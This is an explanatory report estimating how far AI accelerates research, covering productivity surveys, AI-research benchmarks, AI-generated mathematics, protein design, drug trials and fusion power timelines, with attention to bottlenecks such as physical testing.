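METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' work with a coding agent to estimate how much faster it made the tasks they used it for. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit, since people don't create ten times as much value just because AI makes some of their tasks ten times faster. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of time saved on code, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

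A survey's answer choices can add to the error. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists wrote a review of research with an AI assistant and then estimated how much it had sped up their work. The choices went from "no speedup" to two or three times faster, so a scientist who thought the work had gone 50 percent faster could not answer accurately. The study also had no comparison group working without AI.

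Self-reports may be more useful for tracking changes over time, because a steady exaggeration would largely cancel out. METR asked about each date in the same wording, and respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its unaided value in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's trials show a change in the same direction. However, respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory more than a year later.

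### Evidence from AI research

Some of the newest evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research concerns more than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments. On each of eight machine learning problems, the model under test decides which experiment to run and interprets the result. A second AI, the same one for every model tested, writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each model tested gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip.

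Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts the same problems and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that matches that attempt's score in half the computing time gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before then.

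Contestants ran their experiments one after another, so a higher multiplier means less waiting as well as lower costs, which makes it a better guide to s than most productivity figures. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they ignored speed and compared only the final results. By that measure, the models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. AI has sped up much more at matching an expert's result than at surpassing one.

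None of the 540 AI submissions examined for novelty contained a component that was new to the field, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The result is therefore better evidence of what a contestant can do in 40 hours of computing than of a weakness in AI.

The companies' own figures on staff productivity are harder to interpret, because they don't measure how much faster research gets done. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's reports that its staff contribute code faster and run a record number of experiments per active experimenter. According to *Vibe Coding*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI writes 75 percent of the company's new code, with engineers approving it. But an engineer might spend as long specifying and reviewing the AI's code as they once spent writing it themselves, and a laboratory can run more experiments without learning proportionally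 more.

Estimates for the whole research process are more useful. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document on Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). In an assessment six weeks later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. METR identified no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

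### Fields with slow experiments

An AI researcher can often test an idea within hours. In *TasteVal*, scoring an attempt usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Chance could explain the drop because there were so few problems, and the human experts used for comparison had seen their scores. Still, scientists in most fields don't have a quick and accurate score to work from.

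Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. In a survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, one biomedical researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a fixed amount of time, and another that measuring an effect three months after a treatment takes three months. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reports, but only 1 percent saw it doing so in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals (R&D World, *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*). A speed-up measured on reading, writing or programming should therefore carry over fairly well to the same tasks in fusion or cancer research, but it doesn't carry over to the experiments.

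Better judgment about which experiments to run could matter even more where experiments are slow. Suppose a team developing a reactor wall needs six year-long radiation tests, each planned from the results of the last. If AI chose the tests so well that three were enough, the team would save three years, although each test would still take a year. A forecaster using the model from the previous section might have counted those three years as pure waiting.

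The 2.3 from *TasteVal* may not apply to those tests, because the models there could learn from many quick attempts and a team with a one-year test can't. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The best humans measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. That mistake could waste a year in the radiation tests, compared with perhaps an afternoon in machine learning.

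### From hours saved to project length

Suppose scientists who work 45 hours a week report that AI saves them seven of those hours. If the same work now takes 38 hours, it takes 84 percent as long. A ten-year project would then take 8.4 years if every hour saved shortened it. The table shows the results under other assumptions, all of them invented.

| Assumption | Length of a ten-year project |
|---|---|
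| Every hour saved shortens the project | 8.4 years |
| Scientists' work sets the pace 40% of the time, and waiting the rest | 9.4 years |
| The same, but only half of the saved hours go to the project | 9.7 years |
| As in the second row, but AI also makes two one-year experiments unnecessary | 7.4 years |

Scientists may use the saved hours to start other projects, generate hypotheses that nobody has time to test or go home earlier. Checking AI output may also use up some of the time. In a survey reported in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, people who use AI at work said they saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking and fixing its output. If the 11 hours are the saving before checking, the net saving is less than five.

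The scientists' estimate of seven hours saved could also be wrong. The developers in METR's trial thought their tasks took 80 percent as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119 percent as long. If the scientists misjudged their time by the same proportion, their work would be taking about a quarter longer with AI, not 16 percent less time. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that a slowdown now seems unlikely, but a forecaster should allow for a saving well below seven hours.

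The effect could also be larger. If seven hours is an average, it may include scientists who rarely use AI, while the people doing a project's critical work use it constantly. Time saved by one specialist can also matter more than the average if everyone else is waiting for that person's results.

The example assumes scientists use AI only as an assistant, which is the biggest reason to expect a larger speedup. OpenAI's survey suggests AI made the affected tasks twice as fast, which would mean they used to fill about 14 hours of the week, or 31 percent. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, a ten-year project limited only by scientists' work would still take 6.9 years. To shorten it further, AI would have to take over some of the work done in the other 31 hours, and transformative AI would by definition do most of the intellectual part of that work.

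## Evidence from finished discoveries and products

Time saved on single tasks matters to a forecast only if it leads to finished work, such as a proof, a tested material or an approved drug. That depends largely on how long it takes to test whether a new idea is right. A computer can check some proofs within hours, while a drug company may spend ten years learning whether a molecule helps patients.

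### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 percent of the problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so a failed attempt uses little computing. In August, OpenAI had solved ten other open problems, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the solutions at roughly $2,000.

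Those three hours don't include checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results in the October release came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one because a sign error invalidated its argument and two because they relied on that argument. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

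Amdahl's law therefore applies even in mathematics. Suppose a proof used to take a year to find and a month to check. If AI finds it instantly but people still check it by hand, the total time falls from 13 months to one, and better AI cannot reduce it further. Checking proofs by computer removes most of this limit. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours finding a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more writing and verifying the formal proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

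How quickly AI solves a problem doesn't show how much earlier the result arrived than it would have without AI. Infobae reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were already working on Navier-Stokes and alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied. If people were close to an answer, AI brought it forward by much less than the age of the problem suggests.

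Fermat's Last Theorem is a clearer case, because Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s and the remaining job was to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents did this in 11 days. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code in the Lean language, more than five times the size of its main library, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the project's software platform. Buzzard holds a five-year grant to do the same job. The agents took less than 1 percent of that time, though the 11 days don't include the time people spent building the platform. Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the proof (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). Anthropic notes that the agents' plan closely followed Wiles's original route.

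A solved problem may also have little practical effect. In November OpenAI released an AI-made algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from warehouses. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the problem it solves among the two big open problems in optimization. The number of steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. But this guarantee is about the worst case, and companies already solve enormous linear programs with older methods. Leonid Khachiyan found the first algorithm with a weaker guarantee of this type in 1979, and engineers mostly kept using the simplex method because it was faster in practice.

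Mathematics is a poor guide to fields that need experiments because mathematicians can check an answer quickly and lose little if it is wrong. Quick checking also lets companies improve AI models by training them on millions of problems and automatically rewarding correct answers, whereas there aren't millions of finished reactors to train on. But computers can check some of the work in large engineering projects, such as parts of their control software, and a forecaster can use a large speed-up factor for that work.

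### Protein design

Protein design is the next step up in difficulty because the designs have to be tested in a laboratory, although a laboratory can test hundreds of them. In November 2026, OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five proteins involved in disease. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the shapes of the small proteins. A specialized biology model then proposed their chemical sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make.

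Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 candidates tested, or about 11 percent, attached to their targets. One target had 18 hits and another had only one. Changing an existing design was easier. When OpenAI's researchers had the model redesign the parts of six small antibodies that grip their target, 128 of 182 versions still attached.

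The work is new in that a general-purpose model did much of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presents this as a way to switch between design tasks without retraining. The results don't show that protein design has become faster. The developers of RFdiffusion, an older specialized model, had reported higher hit rates, although OpenAI notes that these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define a hit. A protein that attaches to its target also needs much more work before it could become a medicine.

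A hit rate of 11 percent is useful if a laboratory can test 322 candidates. Suppose a fusion company had a list of reactor-wall materials with the same hit rate, but each test took a year and the company could run only ten at a time. It would have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one good material in the first year. To be 95 percent sure of finding one, it would need to test 26 materials, which would take three years. Better AI could help by raising the hit rate, and more test equipment would help just as directly.

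### Published science

Most fields have no automatic check or quick laboratory test. Scientists report their results in papers, and others may take years to find out which results hold up. The largest study of AI's effect on this process is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), later published in Nature. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

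To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model and compared its choices with those of human experts. It scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means that it flagged every AI paper and nothing else. According to the University of Chicago, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so AI users do not seem to have just split their work into more, weaker papers.

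Across science as a whole, the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent and scientists' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers toward subjects that already have plenty of data.

A forecaster should not use 3.02 as a speed-up factor. The scientists were not randomly assigned to use AI, and early adopters may already have had more money, larger teams or more ambition. If they would have published twice as many papers as non-adopters anyway, AI's own effect would be a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the AI in the study is also older and narrower than current models. Publishing three times as many papers doesn't bring a particular milestone three times closer, especially if the extra papers are on other topics.

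The narrowing may speed up projects in popular fields with good data, because they get extra attention. It could delay a milestone that depends on an idea few people are working on, because AI may draw researchers away from it. The range of topics declined by less than 5 percent, which is too little to justify a large adjustment either way.

### The disowned study of materials research

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a study that seemed to trace AI's benefits from ideas to products. It reported that at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams with an AI tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder. The European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service referred to the study, according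 to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

MIT disowned the study in May 2025. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt it and alerted the university, which reviewed it confidentially. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the two economists say they have no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. Student privacy law prevents MIT from publishing what the review found. According to The Atlantic, the repository that hosted the paper removed it because of concerns about the data and because ethics-board requirements had not been completed.

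Forecasters should now give the study no weight. Suppose someone expected a new reactor-wall material in ten years, then shortened the forecast to 6.9 years after reading about the 44 percent gain. They should return to ten years unless other evidence supports a shorter time. They should not go beyond ten, because unreliable data showing that AI helps is not evidence that it doesn't.

Removing the study's effect on a forecast completely means also dropping any part that relies on other documents repeating its numbers, such as a bank report. It also means dropping the study's finding that gains shrink from materials to patents to products. Someone who expects bottlenecks may find that pattern believable, but it comes from the same data as the 44 percent figure.

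### Drugs

Drug development offers better evidence because companies must test each drug in stages and many of the results become public. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials check for signs that the drug works, and Phase III trials test it in many more patients before regulators decide whether to approve it.

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) were the first to assess how drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies were doing in clinical trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, they identified 75 that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, of these drugs, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. The Phase I success rate was about 87 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry. Because the Phase II figure covers only ten drugs, the true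 rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12 and 74 percent.

Analysts also disagree about what to compare that 40 percent with. Jayatunga and colleagues considered it normal for the industry. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites the data company PitchBook, which puts the industry average at 29 percent. Against that average, the AI drugs look considerably better than ordinary.

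A newer count avoids part of this problem by comparing similar companies over the same period. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes drug programs at small companies that IQVIA had verified were using AI. Over the latest three-year window, 75 percent of these programs succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for small companies without AI. Phase II success rates were about the same for both groups, and too few drugs had reached the end of Phase III to compare. Roland gives no exact number of AI programs but calls the group relatively small.

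Both counts show an advantage in Phase I but no clear one in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes this to what each phase tests. Phase I results depend mostly on the molecule's properties, such as its safety and how the body handles it, which AI is good at designing for. Phase II results depend on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI hasn't yet been shown to choose better targets. Bender and colleagues, whose objection *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarizes, give AI less credit for the Phase I advantage because most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

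If AI did cause the Phase I advantage, that advantage would matter even if Phase II success rates did not improve. Suppose that, without AI, a drug has a 50 percent chance of passing Phase I, 40 percent of passing Phase II and 50 percent of passing all later stages, which gives it a 10 percent chance overall. Raising the Phase I chance to 87.5 percent raises the overall chance to 17.5 percent. If four companies each test one such drug for the same disease, with independent results, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 34 to 54 percent. The first effective treatment could then arrive sooner even if no trial ran faster.

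### Faster discovery, slower trials

Drug companies report large time savings in the work that precedes clinical trials. Novartis says it now takes an average of 18 months to two years to get from starting a project to having a drug candidate, down from three years, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic*. Novo Nordisk says it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, the total has fallen from 64 weeks to about 12. More than half of the saving comes from needing fewer rounds, and the rest from running each round faster.

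These are the companies' own figures, and they may come from their most successful projects. Sanofi's Matt Truppo expects AI to cut early discovery times by 20 to 25 percent within two years across more than 100 programs, and perhaps by half within five years. Vertex gave about 50 AI companies access to its data on 10,000 compounds, but none produced a working drug, according to Rawat in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*.

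Even much faster discovery has a limited effect on a project's total length. If a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, including three years of discovery, halving the discovery time would save 18 months, or about 12 percent of the total, and making discovery instant would save three years.

The drug industry as a whole hasn't become faster yet. Roland reports that total development time grew in 2025 and matched its ten-year high, because trials took longer and companies waited longer between them. Slow patient recruitment was an important cause. In Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value*, Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, warns that AI will send too many drug candidates into trials when finding patients is already difficult. Faster discovery could therefore lengthen the wait for each drug's trial.

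AI has occasionally removed a step in clinical testing. Sanofi says an AI-assisted analysis let it skip a dose-selection study for the asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. This is the best example so far of AI shortening the slow part of drug development, though it is one company's account of one drug.

### The first approvals

Rawat reports that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any AI-designed drug by late November 2026. Two drugs are closest to becoming the first, in different ways.

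Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Singh's *AI in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the company had a candidate 18 months after identifying the target, compared with a traditional time of three to four years. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a Phase II trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 milliliters less. The trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works.

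The first patient in the Phase III trial received rentosertib in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026), which is longer than the roughly two years AI saved in discovery. Each of the 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the company expects the study to run until the end of 2029 (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*). Much of the extra time presumably goes to recruiting patients at 47 hospitals and analyzing the results. Better tools or more hospitals could shorten some of that time, but not the 52 weeks of treatment.

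Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, could win approval much sooner. Takeda, which has data on nearly 3,000 patients, says the FDA has accepted its application and plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027. In a direct comparison, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a drug already on the market. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as designed with AI. Both drugs act on the same protein, TYK2, so AI may have helped produce a better molecule for a target that researchers already understood.

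Forecasts of the "first AI-discovered drug" need a precise definition of the term. Insilico calls its Phase III trial the first for a drug driven by generative AI, although zasocitinib has already been through Phase III. Some forecasters might count zasocitinib, but requiring AI to have chosen the target as well would exclude it and make the likely date later, about 2030.

Other candidates have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery: Clinical Failures, Regulatory Reality, and the Validation Crisis* lists several, including REC-994 from Recursion Pharmaceuticals, which showed limited benefit. Nearly nine in ten drugs that enter trials are never approved, so a few failures are weak evidence about AI.

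All the clinical results so far also come from drugs found with older AI. Rentosertib had a special FDA designation by February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, and the drugs in Jayatunga and colleagues' count had entered trials by the end of 2023. If 2026 models choose targets much better than their predecessors did, Phase II results won't show it for several years. The absence of approved drugs is therefore weak evidence against AI's ability to find good ones. It is better evidence of how long testing takes, because a drug that AI designs today will go through much the same trials.

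### How dependable the acceleration is in each field

| Field | Faster ideas | Faster testing | Faster products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Yes, on hundreds of open problems | Yes, when the proof is in Lean | Finished proofs, but few known uses so far |
| Protein design | New designs work, but speed is unmeasured | Not shown | Not shown |
| Published science | AI users publish more, but the cause is unclear | Not shown | Not shown |
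| Industrial materials | Unknown since MIT disowned the best-known study | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drugs | Yes, according to the companies | One skipped study, while trials overall got longer | No FDA approval, but more success in Phase I |

AI reliably speeds up work whose results a computer can check. It probably also speeds up early drug discovery at companies with plenty of data, where reported savings and Truppo's forecast imply a factor of about 1.3 to 2 for most programs. For clinical trials and other long physical tests, a forecaster should start by assuming no speed-up (a factor of 1) and raise the factor only for a specific reason, such as a study that AI has made unnecessary.

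Approval of zasocitinib in early 2027 shouldn't change these factors much, since the drug still went through large trials before Takeda applied. A rise in Phase II success among recently designed drugs would be stronger evidence that AI models of disease have improved. A sustained fall in total development time, which grew in 2025, would be the first industry-wide sign that generating ideas faster was getting products finished sooner.

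## Fusion power

A fusion plant would join light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and turn the energy released into electricity. The fuel has to be so hot that it becomes a plasma, in which electrons break away from their nuclei. Some machines hold the plasma with magnets, most often in a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak. Others crush a tiny capsule of fuel with lasers or electrical pulses.

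The term "fusion breakthrough" can refer to very different milestones. The easiest is plasma gain, in which the reaction releases more energy than went into the fuel. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a government laser laboratory in California, achieved this in December 2022. No other machine has, as Shankland explains in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026).

A power plant also has to produce more electricity than it uses, and NIF is a long way from that. Its reaction released 3.15 megajoules, less than 1 percent of the roughly 422 megajoules of electricity that the lasers used, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, NIF's lasers also fire only one to three times a day, while a power plant's would have to fire about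 ten times a second. The startup Pacific Fusion hopes to reach an intermediate step by 2030, getting more fusion energy out than its machine stores, according to Green Prophet's *A billion dollar bet on Pacific Fusion's New Mexico campus* (2026).

Nobody has yet produced net electricity from fusion or sold fusion power to a grid. Here, first grid electricity means the first month in which a fusion plant sells more electricity than it draws from the grid, because a plant could sell a little power while buying much more. The last milestone, 10 percent of world energy, would take thousands of plants.

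### Forecasts in late 2026

Helion, a company in Washington State, has the earliest target. It has promised Microsoft that its first plant, Orion, will be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. But *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion has removed from its website a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by then. An executive said in the summer that the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030. It is unclear whether Orion has to supply any electricity in 2028.

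Some physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like the company's prototype, Polaris, probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel probably couldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around it, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the fuel cools. In February 2026 the company reached 150 million degrees and fused deuterium with tritium, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026). This shows Polaris can make a hot plasma, but it doesn't settle the argument about losses.

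Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a spin-off from MIT, is building a tokamak called SPARC to reach plasma gain. Volný's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* gives 2027 as the target. CFS expects its first power plant, ARC, to deliver 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The physics behind this plan is better established than the physics behind Helion's, because researchers have decades of data from tokamaks. But the plan leaves very little time to learn from SPARC before building ARC.

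The Fusion Industry Association surveyed 56 companies in 2026, and 71 percent expected a fusion plant to deliver power to the grid by the 2030s. More than two-thirds of the 35 companies in the 2021 survey had also expected it in the 2030s, so the industry's expected decade has hardly changed in five years, though *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Physics World, 2026) describes the 2026 result as growing confidence. These companies have to raise money, which gives them a reason to name early dates.

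Researchers outside the fusion companies mostly give later dates. The European Commission presented a fusion strategy in December 2026 that includes two pilot facilities, which it wants running by the early 2030s, according to dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy*. In ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026), the Spanish physicist José Manuel Perlado expects them between 2034 and 2036, with plants on the grid four or five years later. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could make net electricity by the late 2030s, but he thinks early plants will need about ten years of testing and that a commercial reactor is more likely around mid-century.

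| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Orion starts operating | 2028 |
| Helion | Orion at full power | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| CFS | ARC supplies the grid | Early 2030s |
| 71% of companies surveyed | First plant supplies the grid | By the 2030s |
| Cowley | Pilot plant makes net electricity | Late 2030s |
| Perlado | European plants on the grid | 2038–2041 |
| UK government's STEP project | Plant starts operating | Early 2040s |
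| Cowley | Commercial reactor | Around 2050 |

The forecaster's median date for fusion to first supply electricity to the grid is 2040, between the companies' dates and those of the more cautious physicists. This is a reasonable baseline if the forecaster also allows for the poor record of earlier predictions.

### How earlier dates slipped

In 1968 the physicist David J. Rose predicted that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years and that power might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later, which would have been 2003 at the latest. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints the forecast.

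In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected statements about fusion's arrival from 45 publications and fitted a curve to them. The expected wait for a first demonstration plant was 19.3 years in the early 1990s, 28.3 in the early 2000s, 27.8 in the early 2010s and 17.8 in the early 2020s. If the last figure refers to 2022, the expected dates were about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date therefore slipped by almost 30 years over the first two decades and held steady over the third. The data are rough, since the researchers counted even old jokes ("Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy") as forecasts, mostly for commercial plants. A straight-line fit shows no statistically significant trend.

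ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has the best-documented delays. It is an experiment and won't generate electricity. Its first target was the mid-2010s, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), and this later moved to 2025. The current schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and moves deuterium-tritium operation from 2035 to 2039. In a presentation on the new schedule, ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, blames late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans. In one case, engineers found cracks in the heat shield's cooling pipes and decided to replace all 23 kilometers of them.

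Better AI might have spotted the unrealistic plans, and perhaps the cracks, but it couldn't have shortened much of the welding. Europe took 16 years and more than 2 million hours of work to make its five sections of ITER's vacuum vessel (OKdiario, *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara*, 2026). The project has run slightly ahead of its new schedule since adopting it, according to ITER (2025).

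Helion's record is shorter but no better. It once expected its Polaris machine to demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it produces. Forecasters should therefore treat a company's date as close to the earliest possible date.

### What AI can shorten

AI has helped fusion research most in simulating and controlling plasma. Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026), in *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, interviewed 25 experts for Google DeepMind, which has its own fusion team. Detailed simulations can take weeks on a supercomputer and many months without one, so researchers now train AI models, called surrogates, to give nearly the same answers much faster. AI has also learned to adjust a tokamak's magnets in real time and reduce disruptions, the sudden losses of control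 that end experiments and damage machines. It can identify past disruptions accurately, but nobody has shown that it can predict new ones on a more powerful machine early enough to stop them.

DeepMind and CFS are working together on TORAX, software that joins several AI models into one simulation of a plasma. In POWER Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*, CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, says a digital copy of SPARC will compress "years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization". But CFS's papers on ARC list areas of physics where the company still needs data from SPARC itself, which a simulation can't supply. Princeton's STELLAR-AI, which will combine AI with simulations and experiments, won't launch fully until 2027, according to The Daily Princetonian (2026), so it has no results to judge yet.

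AI also has little good data to learn from. Griffin and colleagues found that fusion laboratories have plenty of raw measurements, but the checked collections may cover only a few hundred or a few thousand test runs. Most come from a single machine, and because experiments are expensive, researchers tend to choose safe settings that resemble earlier ones. One expert called the data from the Joint European Torus, a tokamak that ran for 40 years in England, a "stranded asset" because releasing it may need the agreement of several institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is trying to ease the shortage with a shared catalog of fusion data, which Gahle and Barbarino (2026) describe in *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project*. AI can help clean and label old measurements, but it can't recover data from conditions that no machine has produced.

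**Magnets and plant design.** AI could do much of this work. For example, the twisted shape of a stellarator, a type of magnetic fusion machine, is very hard to optimize. A Princeton project called StellFoundry uses surrogates, which are fast approximations of full simulations, to test thousands of shapes in seconds instead of hours or days. This makes one calculation hundreds or thousands of times faster, but not the whole design process. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), however, has already finished much of its design work. It tested its first large magnet in 2021 and had tested 13 of the main magnets for SPARC, its demonstration machine, by August 2026.

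**Materials and fuel.** In most designs, fusion releases neutrons that damage the reactor and make parts of it radioactive. AI can propose alloys and estimate how they will age, but engineers still have to expose samples to neutrons and wait for the results. Construction of the main building at IFMIF-DONES, a facility in Spain for these tests, began only in August 2026, according to Europa Press' *DONES actualiza el acceso a nuevos observadores al proyecto de materiales* (2026). Tritium, one of the fuels, is rare, so a plant would have to breed its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium. So far researchers have bred tritium only under laboratory conditions. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory told Gizmodo that nobody has shown a plant could breed, extract and recycle tritium fast enough, and that showing this needs dedicated test equipment.

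A first plant may not need full solutions to these problems, because it could sell power for a month with walls that wear out quickly and tritium it has bought. Thousands of plants couldn't run that way, so materials and fuel matter far more for the 10 percent milestone than for the first plant.

**Licensing and grid connection.** Licensing seems to be a smaller obstacle in the United States, which doesn't regulate fusion plants as it does nuclear fission reactors. Helion received its two state licenses in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026) and says it has every regulatory approval it needs to build and operate Orion. Connecting to the grid could take longer. CFS applied for a connection in April 2026, and four to six years can pass between the start of the grid operator's studies and the first electricity (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026).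 AI could do the calculations in those studies quickly, but crews would still have to string new power lines.

**Construction and operation.** AI can plan deliveries and catch design errors before construction starts, but most of the construction time still goes on making and assembling large parts. Getting the machine to run steadily also takes a long time. Bécoulet expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, but only in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds. The engineer Mohamed Abdou says a failure inside the plasma chamber could take months to repair.

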